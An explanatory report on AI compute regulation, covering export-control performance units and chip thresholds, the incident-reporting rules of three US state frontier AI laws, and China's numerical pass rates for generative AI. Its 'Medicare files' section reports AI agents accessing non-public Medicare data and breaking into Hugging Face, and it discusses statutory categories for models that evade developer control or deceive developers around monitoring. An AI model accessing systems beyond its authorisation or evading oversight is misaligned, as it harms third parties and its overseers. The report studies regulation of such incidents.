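Raising the threshold did not fix the unit. By the early 2000s cheap processors could do several short operations in the time of one long one, mainly to handle sound and video. The formula counted a 16-bit operation as half a 64-bit one, so a processor that did four 16-bit operations in place of one 64-bit operation scored 4 × 1/2 = 2, twice as much, although it was no better at the simulations that worried the Defense Department. The Bureau of Industry and Security complained that the formula overstated scientific capability by up to a factor of two. It also found the formula hard to calculate and poor at separating clusters of off-the-shelf machines from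 vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers.

The replacement, agreed with about 40 governments in December 2005 and in force in the United States from April 2006, ignores short numbers altogether:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + …

Here R is a processor's peak speed on numbers of 64 bits or more, in trillions of operations per second (teraflops), and W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops. The unit includes a policy judgment, because the Bureau called the 0.3 a "rough approximation" of how the two kinds of machine had compared on real applications.

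The new limit for computers was 0.75 weighted teraflops, equivalent to about 0.83 teraflops for a vector machine and 2.5 for any other machine. Officials chose it partly because Chinese institutions had already built clusters of ordinary parts that ranked among the world's fastest computers, so a lower limit would have restricted sellers without denying China much. They based several lesser limits on the performance of particular products. To replace the old figure of 6 MTOPS, for example, they found that an Intel 386 processor scored about that, calculated its score under the new formula and rounded up.

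### Total processing performance

A chip with no 64-bit arithmetic would score zero in weighted teraflops but could still be excellent for AI. Physics simulations need long numbers because rounding errors build up over many steps. Neural networks tolerate rounding much better, so developers train and run them mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. When the United States began to control AI chips in October 2022, it had to resume counting operations on short numbers, which it had stopped counting in 2006.

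The current unit, which got its name in the October 2023 revision, is total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS means trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The TPP formula doubles this number because each step is two operations. Manufacturers' teraflops figures already count both, so in practice TPP is teraflops times bit length. If a chip handles several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

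*BIS Reverses Course*, a guide to the rules by the hardware contractor Introl, gives the speed of Nvidia's H200 on 16-bit numbers as 989.5 teraflops, so the chip's score is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same score, 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Two engineers with the same data sheet will get the same answer, provided they know that the regulations exclude the doubled speed Nvidia advertises for data with a particular pattern of zeros. With that speed, the H200 would score 31,664, above the most important threshold in the current rules.

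The 2023 revision added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic in square millimetres. The H200's logic covers 814 mm², so its density is about 19. Without it, a buyer could combine many small chips, each under the limit, into a machine as powerful as the controlled ones.

### What bit length does to a count of operations

Multiplying by bit length cancels the speed gained by using shorter numbers, at least on chips like the H200, where halving the length doubles the speed. The older units did not do this.

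| Unit | Credit for a 16-bit operation, relative to a 64-bit one | Credit for an 8-bit operation |
|---|---|---|
| Composite theoretical performance | 1/2 | about 0.42 |
| Adjusted peak performance | none | none |
| Total processing performance | 1/4 | 1/8 |

The cancellation can fail. If a new chip ran 4-bit arithmetic three times as fast as 8-bit, its score would rise by 50%, whether or not anyone could train a good model with 4-bit numbers.

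A law that counts plain operations per second has a bigger problem, because a chip can perform more of them on numbers with fewer bits. Executive Order 14110, the American order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on computing clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*) but did not specify a bit length. It takes about 101,000 H200s to reach that speed on 16-bit numbers, but only about 50,500 on 8-bit numbers, so the owner of a cluster of 70,000 could argue either that it had to be reported or that it did not.

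Thresholds for total training compute, such as the EU's 10^25 operations, are less sensitive to the bit length of the arithmetic. Training a given model on given data takes the same number of operations at any bit length. The method that multiplies parameters by tokens does not use chip speed, but the method based on chip-hours does. A developer who trained with 8-bit arithmetic but put the chip's 16-bit peak speed into the chip-hours formula, with the correct utilisation, would report half the true total.

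### Chips designed to fit under the limit

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 (the same product of speed and bit length, not yet called TPP) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and had a connection speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but a connection speed of 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia later reduced the H100's connection speed to make the H800, which was still legal to sell even though it scored more than three times the 4,800 threshold. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

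A year later the government removed the connection speed from the test. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) contains the revision, and the trade lawyers at Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), described the package as closing loopholes. For data-centre chips, the limits became:

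| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower (licence or advance notice) | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower (licence or advance notice) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Nvidia also designed chips to fit these thresholds. Its RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, scored about 5,285, so it made a version for China, the 4090 D, that scored about 4,708. For data centres it made the H20, which scored 2,368 with a density of about 2.9. These figures are just under the thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2, so no row of the table covered the H20.

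The H20 also showed that TPP leaves out memory speed, which often matters more than arithmetic speed when a chip generates text, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again and again. The H20 had faster memory than the H100 but less than a sixth of its TPP. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence after all, because of its memory and connection speeds, but it allowed sales again that summer.

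Before 2006, officials considered including memory and connection speeds in the formula. They decided against it because the terms were hard to define and the calculation would have needed more of the manufacturers' confidential data. A limit on memory speed has existed since January 2026, but it is separate from the TPP formula.

### The rules in late 2026

The H200's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 limit, so exporting it to China still requires a licence. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, officials review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. They previously presumed refusal for these chips, as they still do for faster ones.

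The rule names two chips that qualify, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Introl puts the MI325X at 20,800, 1% under the limit. The limit seems to have been set to fit the chip, as it was with the Intel 386, since AMD had already been selling the MI325X for about a year. The rule also covers only chips that were on sale in the United States when it was published. That condition does more to prevent another H20 than any change to the numbers would, because a chip designed afterwards to score 20,999 would not qualify.

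Shipments of a product to China and Macau also may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States, with no financial interest in any party to the deal, must test a sample from each shipment and confirm the specifications in the application, including TPP. Few duties on AI companies define so clearly who checks compliance. This is possible here because a laboratory can measure a chip's speed in a few hours.

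The limit has had little effect on how many H200s reached China. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, but said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no reason, that the Chinese government was also restricting imports, and that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

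Chinese companies could also rent computing time on chips they could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as the American controls tightened, and how data centres there sold computing time to customers in China. In response, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November. It requires a licence to supply controlled chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt. The rule also extends the ordinary licence requirement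 to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate, at one data centre or across several that share work, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Each H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them are under the limit and 758 are over it. Because the limit is on speed, it allows any amount of computation given enough time. A customer who rented exactly 12,000,000 TPP for a year and ran the chips at 40% of peak speed could perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations on 16-bit numbers, just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk, or twice that on 8-bit numbers.

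Adding up TPP is easier than the rest of this duty, which requires a supplier to find out who ultimately owns the data centre's customers and how much of the capacity they use. The supplier is liable only for what it knows. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers are expected to keep records of the data centre's own customer checks and to treat a refusal to provide them as a warning sign. The Bureau also maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since 2023, a position that Morrison Foerster's lawyers call contestable. A better unit would not settle that dispute, because it is about the meaning of "for an entity".

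Ansari argues more broadly that chip controls assume an ability to verify who uses a chip after its sale, detect smuggling, and stop buyers from combining weaker chips, but provide none of these abilities. The November rule creates paperwork for verifying users, but Ansari's criticism still applies if a buyer lies.

### How the numbers went out of date

One H200 performs about 67 teraflops on 64-bit numbers. Even at the lower weight of 0.3, that is 20 weighted teraflops, about 27 times the 2006 limit of 0.75 for an entire supercomputer. The calculation was sound in 2006, and anyone can repeat it today with the same result. But the limit was based on which machines were rare and useful to a military at the time, and those machines are different now.

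A different chip design can make a threshold obsolete even sooner, as the A800 did within weeks. The units lasted longer, a decade or more for MTOPS, and officials replaced them when the machines or the policy concern changed. Short-number arithmetic mattered little when the concern was weapons simulation, but it became the main thing to measure once the concern shifted to AI. A regulator who adopts a unit for AI models should expect to revise the threshold every year or two and to check, less often, whether the unit still measures the right thing.

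Revising a limit is also difficult. By 2006 the President had to report to Congress 60 days before changing the limit for the group of countries that included China and Russia, although that limit had once tripled in three months. Officials also have to keep track of every place where a limit appears in the regulations. A regulation that the government proposed in 1995 and made final in 1996 exempted computers of up to 500 MTOPS from a special review of licence applications. After the general control level rose to 2,000 MTOPS in 1998, every computer that needed a licence on national-security grounds was too fast for the exemption. The Bureau of Industry and Security admitted in 2006 that it had "repeatedly overlooked" the 500 MTOPS figure through several increases in the main limit.

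## California, New York and Illinois: triggers and deadlines

Three American states have enacted laws regulating the companies that develop frontier models. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template, and long passages of the three laws are identical. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the think tank AEI, lists their subjects as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

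New York weakened its law before it took effect. Governor Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and a replacement on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The replacement lowered those limits to $1 million and $3 million.

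The table compares AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which is an unofficial copy, with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
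| Frontier model | training took more than 10^26 operations | same | same |
| Large frontier developer | revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, with affiliates | same | same |
| Catastrophic risk | more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | same | same |
| Incident report | 15 days from discovering the incident | 72 hours from determining that it occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
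| Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | same | same |
| Transparency report on a new model | by the time of deployment | same | same |
| Notice of a material change to the framework | 30 days | same | same |
| Review of the framework | yearly | same | same |
| Summary of any assessment of risk from internal use | every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to |
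| Registration | none | renewed every two years; $1,000 for each day without it | renewed yearly; $1,000 for each day without it |
| Largest penalty for other breaches | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### The 10^26 line and the revenue test

The states' compute threshold is ten times the EU's, so Llama 3.1 405B would fall well below it. The compute total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications", but the laws do not mention synthetic data or allow for error in the estimate.

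McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, used the same threshold of 10^26. The order required developers of models above that threshold to report to the federal government. California enacted its threshold eight months after President Trump revoked the order. In its findings, the California legislature explains that it wanted to cover the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies, but it gives no reason for setting the threshold at 10^26.

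It is unclear whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model is a frontier developer under the California and New York laws. Suppose the original training took 2 × 10^26 operations and the company adds 10^24. The definition of a frontier model includes compute from "the original training run", which suggests that the company has made one. But both states define a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", and this company has used only 10^24 operations. The second reading seems better, because the first would place a developer's duties on almost anyone who adapted a large open model. The European Commission's guidelines avoid this ambiguity with the one-third rule.

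A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, but a frontier model is defined in the past tense, as one that "was trained" with more than that. Halfway through the run, the company is arguably a frontier developer without a frontier model. If the unfinished model caused an incident, the company could argue that it had nothing to report.

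The revenue test determines whether a frontier developer is "large", and only large developers need a safety framework. A start-up that raised $5 billion and trained a model with 10^27 operations, but sold almost nothing, would not be large. It would have to publish basic facts about the model and report incidents, but it would not be fined for failing to, because the penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large developers. A company whose sales rose from $100 million in 2026 to $5 billion in 2027 would become large on 1 January 2028.

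Revenue is easier to audit than compute, but none of the laws defines "gross revenues". A developer that sells through a cloud company might record the customer's whole payment or only its own share. If its revenue is near $500 million, that choice could put it above or below the threshold.

New York and Illinois will each publish a list of registered large developers. California has no such list. Developers must give their ownership, offices and contacts when they register. They do not have to give a compute figure, but both New York and Illinois can ask for more information.

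A 2026 federal order lets an official decide what counts as a covered model. The official can include a dangerous model that took little compute and can adjust the definition as the technology changes. But a developer can't tell from its own records whether its next model will be covered, and another official might decide differently.

Federal officials also acted case by case in June 2026. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. The government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. Their paper, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of regulation less transparent, accountable and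 stable than statutes. Companies can at least plan around the states' threshold, even though it may be a poor measure of danger.

### What counts as an incident

The numbers in "catastrophic risk" describe the size of the harm. New York's original bill used 100 serious injuries or $1 billion, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The current laws use 50 people or $1 billion and exclude falls in share prices. They also require the model to do one of the following:

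- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

None of the laws gives a number for likelihood. The risk has to be "foreseeable and material", so one assessor could dismiss a one-in-10,000 chance of a billion-dollar attack as immaterial while another treated it as serious.

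Developers don't have to report every failure that increases such a risk. They have to report "critical safety incidents", which means any of these:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), or changes to or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
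- a frontier model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Every category of critical safety incident except deception requires harm that has already happened. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until someone was hurt. The separate whistleblower chapter of California's SB 53 defines the term more broadly, to include damage to or loss of property, so the same theft could count as a critical safety incident under that chapter.

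This also limits the 24-hour rule. The 24 hours start when a developer finds that a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone. Since most kinds of incident qualify only after harm has occurred, the rule will mostly help to prevent further injuries.

The 24-hour report goes to the police or another suitable authority, while the ordinary one goes to a state office. California and New York make the ordinary deadline "subject to" the 24-hour rule, so a developer that called the police within a day could argue that it owed the state office no separate report, though it probably owes both. Illinois omits the words "subject to," which mostly avoids this argument.

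### What starts the 15 days and the 72 hours

California's clock starts with "discovering" an incident, and SB 53 does not define the word. Suppose a developer loses control of a model and someone is injured, and the company finds out in stages (the dates are invented):

| What happens | 15 days end | 72 hours end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March: monitoring software raises an alert | 16 March | 4 March |
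| 5 March: an engineer reads it and sees that the model is out of control | 20 March | 8 March |
| 12 March: the safety team learns of the injury | 27 March | 15 March |
| 20 March: the company's lawyers conclude that the event meets the legal definition | 4 April | 23 March |

Under a strict reading of California's law, the 15-day deadline would run from 5 March, when an employee knew what the model had done. Under a lenient reading, it would run from 20 March, when the incident was concluded to be a critical safety incident, because nobody can discover such an incident before concluding that it is one. The gap between these dates is as long as the deadline. The best starting date is probably 12 March, between the two, because by then the company knew every fact that the definition requires.

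Illinois's wording supports that date more clearly. The 72 hours start when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, regardless of when the lawyers finish their analysis. A dispute is still possible if the engineer could have guessed on 5 March that someone was hurt.

New York uses the same test but adds an alternative, 72 hours from "a determination" that an incident has occurred. The law joins the two with "or" and does not say which prevails. A developer that reported on 23 March could claim to have met the deadline, while the Attorney General could reply that it expired on 15 March. The Attorney General's reading makes more sense, since a company could otherwise extend its deadline by delaying its own determination. New York's new AI office, part of the Department of Financial Services, has the power to make rules and could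 use it to settle the question.

None of the laws limits the time between an incident and its discovery. A developer with poor monitoring will discover fewer incidents, and discover them later, but can still report them on time. The laws also don't require developers to keep the alerts and internal messages that would show who knew what on which day. An investigator checking when the reporting period began would depend on whatever records the company kept.

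### "Deploy" and "substantially modified"

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. It does not include making the model available for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating it or, in Illinois, researching it.

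Suppose a developer gives 40 software companies a new model for three months. The companies use it to find flaws in their own products and send back comments on how well it works. The developer says it is evaluating the model, while the companies would say they are using it. The laws do not specify whose purpose counts, so one reader would conclude that a report is due on the first day and another that it is due only at the public launch.

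A model that only the developer's own staff use does not count as deployed, however powerful it is, so the developer does not have to produce a transparency report for it. A large developer must still send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California the developer can choose a different "reasonable" schedule itself, but in New York and Illinois the state must agree to any change.

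The duty to publish also applies to a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, but none of the laws defines that term. Each large developer has to describe in its safety framework how it decides what is substantial. Two companies could therefore make the same change, have different reporting duties, and both comply. Smaller frontier developers have to interpret the term without a framework.

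An outsider judging how much a model has changed might look at its parameters or its abilities, and could reach different results. An old model could become much more capable with no change to its parameters if its developer gave it better tools and let it work ten times as long on each task. The laws also don't say which version is the baseline, so a series of updates, each too minor to report, could add up to a large change.

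Illinois has another gap in 2027. The state seems to require transparency reports from 1 January of that year, because the clause on them sets no later starting date. Large developers must summarise in these reports the risk assessments made under their frameworks, but Illinois does not require a framework until 2028. The gap should be small in practice, because California already requires the same companies to have a framework.

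### The Medicare files

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model working through a task with software tools, opened non-public files of Medicare, a public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told Australia's government on 10 September. Only California's law was in force at the time. If all three had applied, and if such an event counted as a critical safety incident, the deadlines would have depended on the day in August when OpenAI knew enough to recognise it:

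| Law | Deadline if OpenAI knew on 1 August | Deadline if it knew on 31 August | Would a report on 10 September have been on time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 16 August | 15 September | only if OpenAI discovered the incident on or after 26 August |
| New York | 4 August | 3 September | no, unless the law allows 72 hours from a determination, and OpenAI made one on or after 7 September |
| Illinois | 4 August | 3 September | no |

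The notice to Australia would not have satisfied any of these duties, which require a report to a state office. The 24-hour rule would have applied only if the access had put someone in imminent physical danger.

OpenAI's notice came 84 days after the event, and between 44 and 74 of those days passed before the company knew about it. Shortening California's deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would have saved at most 12 days. Better monitoring could have saved several weeks, but none of the laws sets a standard for monitoring.

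The event was probably not reportable in any of the three states. Nobody seems to have stolen a model's weights, and there is no sign of death, bodily injury or a billion dollars of damage. The agent may have carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, but that meets the definition of catastrophic risk only if the harm was large enough. The deception category might still apply, but only if the agent deceived OpenAI itself rather than just getting past someone else's security. OpenAI would also need to have used a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which outsiders can't check.

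OpenAI has proposed closing much of this gap. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August 2026 the company asked California to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. The Medicare case closely fits that description if the agent was in training or under evaluation. Before the proposal, OpenAI's models had also broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover that attack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake.

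Any unauthorised access to another organisation's non-public data could trigger an amended reporting duty, even if it caused no injury. Two people reading the same server logs would usually agree on whether such access had happened. The state would receive more reports, many about minor events, and would need staff to sort them.

### Enforcement and review

In all three states, incident reports are exempt from public-records law, so a filing becomes public only if the developer or an official discloses it. The lack of a public report does not show that a company has filed nothing. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, starting on 1 January 2027. New York's summaries start a year later, and Illinois's first is due by 1 January 2029.

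*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This is a fair description of SB 53, which protects employees who report violations and prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk but does not provide for inspections. Illinois will require an annual independent audit covering the sections on frameworks and transparency, but not the one on incident reports.

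The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the minimum revenue for a developer to count as large, whereas the EU's maximum fine rises with a provider's turnover. The state laws base the amount on the severity of the violation but do not specify whether an incident report filed 30 days late counts as one violation or 30.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, defends the law's basic approach. It argues that the approach lets companies with the technical expertise design their own precautions, while producing evidence that government bodies can check and use for later laws. It lists choices that California still faces, including which companies to cover, how much detail to require in frameworks and how to sort incident reports by urgency. It also calls for the state to ensure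 that it receives enough information about serious incidents. The biggest obstacle to that is the narrow definition of an incident, because events outside the definition don't have to be reported, however short the deadline.

The Office of Emergency Services cannot remove that obstacle by itself. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that an earlier draft of the bill would have let the Attorney General make rules, but the legislature removed that power. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but its recommendations need not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

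In making its recommendations, the department must consider whether a company can tell before training that it will be covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The 10^26 threshold does fairly well on the first two criteria, because developers have to plan their compute anyway. It does badly on the third, because California does not require developers to disclose their training compute and the state would have to estimate it from whatever they choose to publish.

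## China's standard for generative AI: numerical pass rates

Unlike the three American state laws, China's security standard for generative AI sets scores that a model must reach. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of prohibited content, and the model should refuse at least 95% of one set of questions and at most 5% of another.

These figures appeared in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards. They are now in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

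The binding law behind both documents is a set of Interim Measures from 2023 (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*). It covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, and defines them without mentioning compute. A model that a company uses only internally is exempt. Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", a criterion with no numerical threshold.

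### The required figures

| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | not specified | at most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Filtered training data, judged by people | 4,000 items of each type (text, images and so on) | at least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, judged by software | 10% of each type | at least 98% acceptable |
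| The model's answers, judged by people | 1,000 questions | at least 90% acceptable |
| The model's answers, judged by software | 1,000 questions | at least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | at most 5% refused |

The last two rows complement each other. A refusal contains no prohibited content, so a model that refused everything would score 100% on the content test. The limit on refusing legitimate questions stops such a model from meeting the standard. Those questions have to cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a provider can't meet the standard by blocking every political topic.

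Only the 5% limit on data sources and the 90% pass rate are in the main text of the national standard. The other figures are in an appendix "for reference", although the sample sizes and pass marks were mandatory in the 2024 document. A pass rate means little without a sample size. If a provider tested only ten answers, a model with a true pass rate of 80% would have a 38% chance of reaching 90%. An official would probably reject such a test, but would have to cite an optional method to explain why.

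The main text also requires a model to refuse all obviously extreme questions and answer all others. Read literally, this requirement allows no errors. The 5% tolerance appears only in the appendix.

### How a provider runs the assessment

1. The provider writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks and every language and type of content the service supports. It also writes two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. It updates all three at least once a month.
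2. It writes procedures and criteria for recognising each of the 31 risks in an answer.
3. It checks samples of the training data.
4. It draws at least 1,000 questions at random from the main bank, puts them to the model and has people judge the answers. It also has software judge the answers to at least 1,000 questions, using a list of keywords or a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories).
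5. It draws 300 questions from each refusal bank and counts the refusals.
6. It writes up the results, with evidence, for its filing.

The provider may do the assessment itself or hire an outside assessor. Under the 2024 document, the company's legal representative must sign an in-house report, as must the managers responsible for the safety assessment and for its legal part. The national standard does not repeat that rule.

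The test applies to the model's output before any filter removes or changes it. Filters can make a large difference. *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* (Woo, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, reports that much of the censorship disappeared when American researchers ran Chinese models on their own computers.

### Filing, and how binding the figures are

According to the Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the provider then sends the provincial internet regulator its assessment report, test questions, list of blocked keywords and rules for labelling data. It also supplies test accounts, some with its filters on and some with them off. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model itself. If the model fails, the provider can change it and resubmit. If it passes, the national regulator,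 the Cyberspace Administration of China, reviews the documents again and does its own technical review before issuing a filing number. A company that only builds a service on someone else's filed model goes through a simpler registration and does not have to submit an assessment report.

So the provider judges the answers first and officials judge them afterwards. The guide gives no pass mark for the official tests.

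The national standard, *GB/T 45654-2025*, is catalogued as recommended, so a provider that misses the 90% mark does not break the law by that alone. Under the 2024 document, a provider may report that it does not conform to a provision if it explains why and describes either an equally effective measure or a plan to comply. The assessment then concludes that the provider partially meets the requirements. But the Article 17 assessment is compulsory, and SESEC, a European standards office in China, describes the 2024 document as the yardstick for it. The figures carry weight mainly because the regulator can withhold a filing number.

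The regulator seems to ask for more than the written minimum. A July 2024 Wall Street Journal report, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, says that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, at least ten times the 2,000 in the standard. They also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, said a special team from the regulator carried out the audit in the company's conference room.

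Companies can also lose access to customers. In July 2023, a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps because they lacked the required licences, according to Xie and Zhao's analysis for the law firm Han Kun, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023). This was two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, and the store cited earlier rules on synthetic content. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it is unclear how carefully companies follow the standard itself, given their rush to develop new models.

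### How often a model with a true rate of 89% passes

Suppose a model would give acceptable answers to 89% of all questions like those in the bank. In a random sample of 1,000, it would be expected to give 890 acceptable answers, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.89 × 0.11), or about 9.9. It needs at least 900 to pass, which is about one standard deviation above the expected number. Under the binomial distribution, the chance of that is about 17%.

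| True rate | Chance of at least 900 acceptable answers in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 87% | 0.2% |
| 88% | 3% |
| 89% | 17% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 91% | 88% |
| 92% | 99% |

The standard compares the score with 90% without allowing for sampling error, so a model that exactly meets the requirement fails almost half the time. A careful provider will therefore aim for about 92%. If the standard required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to reach 90%, a model would need about 918 acceptable answers. The 89% model would then pass only about 0.2% of the time, but more good models would also fail.

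A smaller sample makes it more likely that a model or dataset will pass despite falling short of the requirement. A model whose true refusal rate is one percentage point below the required 95% passes 28% of the time, because that test uses only 300 questions. Training data one percentage point below the required 96% passes about 0.2% of the time, because people check 4,000 items.

The 17% chance of a false pass applies only if the provider draws one sample. Neither document limits the number of draws or requires the provider to report failed ones. With five fresh samples, a model with a true pass rate of 89% would have a 60% chance of passing at least once. The second check, by software, could reduce the chance of a false pass to about 3%, but only if it used a separate sample, which the standard does not require, and both sets of verdicts were accurate.

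The 17% figure also depends on a very large supply of questions. If the bank has only 2,000 questions and the model reliably fails the same 220 of them, a sample of 1,000 covers half the bank, and the chance of passing falls to about 9%. In either case, the result measures the model's performance on questions that its provider wrote.

### What the average hides

The 90% minimum applies to all 31 risks together. The question bank needs at least 50 questions on each of 17 risks, including the promotion of terrorism, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. A model that failed all 50 questions on each of four risks would fail 200 of the bank's 2,000 questions and could still have a true pass rate of 90%. The refusal test is stricter. In a bank of 500 questions, a model that answered all 20 questions on one risk could still refuse 96% of the total, but if it did the same on a second risk, its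 refusal rate would drop to 92% and it would probably fail. A separate minimum for each risk would catch these failures, but it would require many more questions because 50 are too few to measure a rate precisely.

The limit on data sources has a similar weakness. A source can be a single website or an entire open dataset, so a dataset with 4% prohibited content overall is acceptable even if some of its sites have 30%.

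### Training to the test

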